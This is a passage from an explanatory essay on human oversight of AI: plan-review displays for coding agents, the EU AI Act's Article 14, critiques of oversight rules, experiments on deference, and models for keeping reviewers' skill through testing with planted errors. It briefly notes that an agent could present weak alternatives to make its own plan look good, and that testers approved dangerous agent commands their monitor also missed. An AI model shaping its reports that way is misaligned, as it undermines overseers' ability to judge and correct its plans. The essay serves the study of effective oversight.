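The developer knows that furniture customers pay a deposit first and the balance on delivery, so the assumption is false and the repair would block every balance payment. She can see this without reading any code. She might also ask about the payment company's filter, since changing the account may take only one phone call.

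Some parts of this table are more trustworthy than others. An agent can list only the assumptions it has noticed, so a dangerous one may be missing. The 1994 flight-planning program similarly had no way to show that its forecast might be wrong. The rejected options can also mislead if the agent picks weak ones that make its proposal look good. The list of unopened files is more reliable because ordinary software can compile it from a log of what the agent read. But a large program has thousands of such files, so a person or a program still has to choose which ones to show.

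None of the studies of coding agents tested whether a display like this helps people catch bad plans. Mitchell and colleagues recommend showing alternatives before important actions but did not test the idea. The team that had to look for risks the AI had missed found more of them, but it was only one team. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of old and new code less often approved destructive commands without checking them, but this may only be because careful people do both. A display could also mislead people. The pilots who saw a slightly wet runway marked in red gave it too much weight, and a developer could similarly reject a good plan because of a harmless assumption.

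A software company could run the test in a few weeks. It would give developers a mix of sound plans and plans with one planted fault, show each developer the short or the full version at random, and count both the faults they catch and the sound plans they reject. It should also time them, because if the full version takes two minutes longer to read, a developer who sees 30 plans a day would spend an extra hour a day reading.

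## The legal duty of human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will soon require that people can effectively oversee any system the Act classes as high-risk. Employers using these systems will have less choice about oversight than a software company, which can decide for itself whether to test how well its developers catch a bad plan. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

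### What Article 14 requires

According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the demands rise with the risk.

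Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd with a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because later reviewers can simply accept the first label, as most of the groups that reviewed the school in Minab may have done. However, EU or national law can waive the rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of such systems.

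### Which systems, and from when

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, and the rules start on a different date for each. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| | Sensitive uses (Annex III of the Act) | Regulated products (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|
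| What it covers | AI for listed purposes in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement | AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent assessment |
| Examples | Choosing job applicants; deciding who qualifies for public benefits | Some medical devices and toys |
| Original date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
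| Current date | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment moved machinery out of the second group. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the separate law on machinery, and these must also apply by 2 August 2028.

If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling the same model. A private clinic could therefore install a cancer-detection program in 2029 and have none of these duties, if the program first went on sale before August 2028 and its design has not changed significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

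Few of the planners discussed so far would benefit much from Article 14. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and its list of sensitive uses does not include ordinary stock forecasting, bookkeeping or programming. But software that finds adenomas or breast cancers would usually be covered as a regulated medical device. A parcel depot's route program would probably not be covered unless it allocated rounds according to each driver's past behaviour, which the Act treats as a sensitive use in employment.

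A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though it falls in a listed area, for example because it only supports a human assessment. The provider must document this judgement, but no authority has to approve it first. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can lead people to defer to such a system, so that its output becomes the decision in practice. The exception therefore means that the duty to address automation bias does not apply to some of the systems where the bias may do the most harm.

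### The provider's duties and the deployer's

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a city buys a program that assesses benefit claims, the software company is the provider and the city is the deployer.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, build in whatever safeguards are technically feasible, and specify any others that the deployer should put in place. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the city, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, tell claimants that the system is involved in decisions about them, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that the system may put people's health, safety or fundamental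 rights at risk even when used as instructed.

Only the article on providers' duties mentions automation bias, although the deployer controls much of what causes it. The software company can design a clear screen and write honest instructions, but the city decides whether a caseworker has two minutes or 20 for each claim, and whether her manager complains when she overrides the program. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "competence" and "training" that deployers must ensure should include awareness of automation bias. Their reading is sensible, but no court has confirmed it.

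Neither article requires the deployer to maintain a caseworker's skills once the program does the routine work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may become worse at noticing what is missing from them. She could have been competent when her employer chose her to oversee the AI but no longer be competent two years later. The 2026 amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff who use AI. Employers must now support their staff in learning about AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

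### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues against rules of this kind. Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some required that an official be able to override the machine, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them relied on people being able to oversee an algorithm effectively, and Green argued that the evidence suggests people can't.

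He thought such rules could even do harm. An agency that wants to use a faulty or controversial algorithm can point to the official who reviews its output, and the public may accept a tool it would otherwise have rejected. When the tool goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official.

The experiments described earlier support part of this argument, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command and wrong advice misled even very experienced radiologists. But on average, people working with AI did better than people alone. The evidence shows that people are unreliable at catching a system's errors, though not that they always fail, and that their reliability varies greatly with the task, the incentives and the design.

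Green proposed replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan through a democratic process. This would rightly put the burden of proof on the agency, which can run tests that a benefit claimant can't.

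### What oversight is for besides catching errors

Defenders of oversight duties can reply that these duties serve other purposes besides spotting errors on a screen. Someone has to answer for a decision, and a named official can be questioned about it in a way that a program can't. Someone also has to hear appeals. Claimants who appeal bring new evidence, such as a payslip the program never received, so the official doesn't have to find the mistake unaided.

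The head of a benefits office can use the power to stop a system without noticing each wrong refusal. If 50 people from the same street complain in a week, she has reason enough to switch the program off while somebody investigates.

These are good reasons to keep a responsible person in charge, but they don't answer Green's main point. Appeals help only people who know something has gone wrong and have the time and confidence to complain, and no appeal helps someone whose cancer a program missed. An agency that tells the public a person checks every case is also claiming that the person can check them properly, and it needs evidence for that.

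EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered credit scores produced by the German company SCHUFA, which lenders use to decide on loans. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, under this judgment a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on the score, even when a person at the bank has the formal power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still make decisions that count as automated under data protection law.

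### Do officials simply defer?

Green's objection and Article 14 both treat excessive deference as the main danger. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for such deference. Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Other information conflicted with the prediction, so the researchers could see whether participants followed the prediction more readily when it came from an algorithm.

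| Experiment | Participants | More deference to the algorithm than to the expert? | Advice followed more often when it matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes |
| 3 (civil servants) | 1,345 | No | No |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call the pattern in the second experiment selective adherence. People were more likely to follow negative advice about someone when it fitted a stereotype about that person's group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

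If officials behave like this, giving them the power to override a program may not protect the people it treats unfairly. Suppose a program wrongly rates 100 minority applicants and 100 others as likely frauds. If an official corrects 30 of the first group's ratings and 60 of the second's, she reduces the total number of errors but creates a disparity between the groups, because 70 minority applicants are still wrongly rated, compared with 40 of the others.

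The civil servants did not show selective adherence, however, so the evidence for it is mixed. The third experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results in childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, and would mean that awareness can change behaviour, but they had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal.

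The results on deference are more consistent, but they show only that people deferred no more to a machine than to a human expert giving the same advice. People could still have trusted both too much. Skitka's flight task instead compared students who had a faulty aid with students who had none, and those with the aid did worse on the events it got wrong. An official can therefore show no preference for machines and still fail to catch a machine's mistakes. The Dutch experiments do undermine the simpler idea that officials follow whatever a computer tells them, regardless of the case.

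### Proving that somebody was unaware

A legal duty to enable "awareness" is hard to enforce, since awareness is a state of mind. A provider can easily comply by putting a warning in the manual. Vicente and Matute (2026) report that warning people about the risk of AI error makes them less likely to adopt an AI's bias, so a warning may help. But in Skitka's experiments, explaining both omission and commission errors reduced only commission errors.

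Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning about automation bias is not enough to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires *effective* oversight. They would judge a provider by whether its measures work, and would treat the occurrence of automation bias as evidence that the measures had failed.

A court would then have to establish that the bias occurred. A caseworker who approved one wrongful refusal may have deferred to the program, or she may have weighed the evidence and reached the same wrong conclusion herself. Psychologists identify a bias from many decisions, usually in an experiment, and recreating an office's work for one would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions and the time stamps on decisions. If an official approved 200 refusals at ten seconds each, that would suggest she did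 not read them.

Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring program whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. The program picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The selection looks unfair by the provider's measure, but the employer may reasonably judge it fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed percentage. A court can't easily tell whether an overseer who approved this list was biased towards the program.

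A strict duty could also lead providers to overcorrect by designing systems that constantly display warnings about possible errors, and people might then reject good advice. The merchants' overrides reduced a retailer's profit, and in a benefits office, rejecting good advice would also harm claimants.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. These standards matter because authorities presume that a company following an official one complies with the law. In August 2026 the German standards body DIN published the draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for public comment until 7 October. The draft has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements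 in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from a simple checklist to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An experiment is needed to show whether people know when to use a stop button, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

### A model of the ability to check

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, ask how much skill an organisation must keep in case its software fails. They consider people who review work with an automated checker, such as developers who use a program that looks for faults in code. When the checker fails, these people must find the errors without it.

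The model uses a standard measure from psychology called *d′* ("d-prime"), which describes how well a reviewer can tell faulty work from sound work:

*d′* = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly rejected).

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. The second term is necessary because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of errors, but one rejects 5% of the sound work and the other rejects 40%. Their *d′* scores are about 2.5 and 1.1, so the first is much better at telling errors from sound work.

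In the model, evidence from independent sources adds up when *d′* is squared:

(*d′*)² = what an untrained person can see + trained skill + the checker's contribution.

In one of Gan and Gan's examples, these three amounts are 0.25, 2.46 and 6.25, which add up to 8.96. The square root gives a *d′* of 2.99. If reviewers reject 5% of the sound work, z for the errors they catch is 2.99 − 1.645 = 1.35, so they catch 91% of the errors. When the checker fails, the sum falls to 0.25 + 2.46 = 2.71 and *d′* falls to about 1.645. z is then 0, and the reviewers catch 50%.

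Skill also fades. In each period the organisation keeps a fixed share of its skill, 85% in this illustration, and adds whatever it gains from practice and training. Both cost money, so the organisation decides how much to pay for by weighing the cost against the harm from missed errors. Gan and Gan calculated what it would choose with a weak, a medium and a strong checker. The table shows the share of errors its reviewers catch when the checker fails after working for a long time.

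| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker ends up least able to manage without it. This resembles the accounting firm's experience, except that the managers in the model are not complacent. They foresee the loss of skill and accept it, because an extra hour of practice catches few additional errors while the checker is so good. They may be right. Averaged over periods when the checker works and periods when it fails, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. During failures, however, the organisation with the strong checker misses 41.3% and the other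 misses 23.0%.

The choice therefore depends on whether an organisation wants the fewest errors overall or a minimum standard at all times. Guaranteeing that people could always catch at least half of errors would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the strong checker. An organisation that bears only part of the harm has less reason to pay. If the organisation with the medium checker bore 30% of the harm, it would let its reviewers' unaided catch rate fall from 50% to 23%. This is an argument for a legal minimum, since a benefits office doesn't bear most of the harm from a wrongful refusal.

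### How large a reserve of skill

Promising to retrain people when the software fails is not enough, because training takes time. Gan and Gan give a simple example in which people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training starts to help only in the fourth period after the failure. If the organisation needs a skill level of 1 throughout, it must start with

1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37,

because three periods of loss will bring that down to 1.

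By the same arithmetic, the reviewers with the medium checker would need a skill level of 8.31 to catch 90% of errors unaided, more than three times their 2.46. If they started at 8.31 and lost 10% of their skill each period, they would catch about 87% after one period and 81% after three. To still catch 90% when the training took effect, they would have to start at about 11.4.

Few employers would pay for that much practice, and they have alternatives. They can delay decisions, suspend the service, buy a second checker or tell reviewers to be more suspicious. If the reviewers with the medium checker rejected 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they would catch 79% of errors without any additional skill.

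These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates for a real workplace. The model assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed, but the staff who expected Maven to spot old intelligence did not know that it wasn't doing so. The model also assumes that people and software supply independent evidence, but Anthropic's testers tended to miss the same dangerous commands as its classifier. People who miss the same problems as the software improve on it less than the model predicts.

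To apply the model, an organisation would name the errors it must catch and test its staff on new cases with and without the software. It would repeat the tests over the years, record how much unaided work each person did, and measure how long training takes. Gan and Gan suggest a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test, and supervised work for anyone who falls short. American nuclear regulators already have similar rules for reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Those who don't must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Operators must also pass an operating test every year.

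Testing people's skills matters more than requiring a set number of hours of practice. American airline pilots must make three take-offs and landings within 90 days. The long-haul first officers in the Airbus study averaged about seven landings in that time, which would have satisfied the rule, yet long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots.

### Planting known errors

An organisation could plant errors in the work that reviewers check and count how many they catch, without using most of the model. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for coding agents, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a test of this kind. Gan and Gan also use planted errors to measure skill when real errors are rare.

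Planted errors would also reduce the two problems of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe. The organisation knows the right answer because it created the mistake, and it can collect enough decisions to distinguish a habit from a single lapse. A benefits office that planted two errors a week would have about 100 after a year. If its staff caught 80 of them, their true detection rate would probably be between about 72% and 88%, which is precise enough to tell good oversight from a formality. The method works less well for disputed questions, such as whether a shortlist is fair.

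An office that counts how many planted errors its staff catch must also record how many sound decisions they reject, and it must withdraw each planted error before it affects a claimant. It should run some tests with the software on and others with it off. A caseworker who catches 90% of the errors alone but 40% when the software recommends the wrong decision still has her skill but defers too much to the software, so more practice would not help her. If she catches 40% in both tests, she needs training.

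The count doesn't measure how quickly skill is fading or how much will remain when help arrives. Measuring that is difficult even with Gan and Gan's method. In their example, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases is too imprecise to detect the skill lost in one period, so an employer would need to combine results from many people or wait longer between tests. Most employers would do better to start with the count and add the calculation of reserves only where a software failure would be dangerous and they could not suspend the work.

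Reviewers may also learn to spot the kinds of error that testers plant but still miss other kinds. For planners, the test should include lists with the best plan removed. Every option on such a list could be sound, so a planner who only looked for faults would find none.
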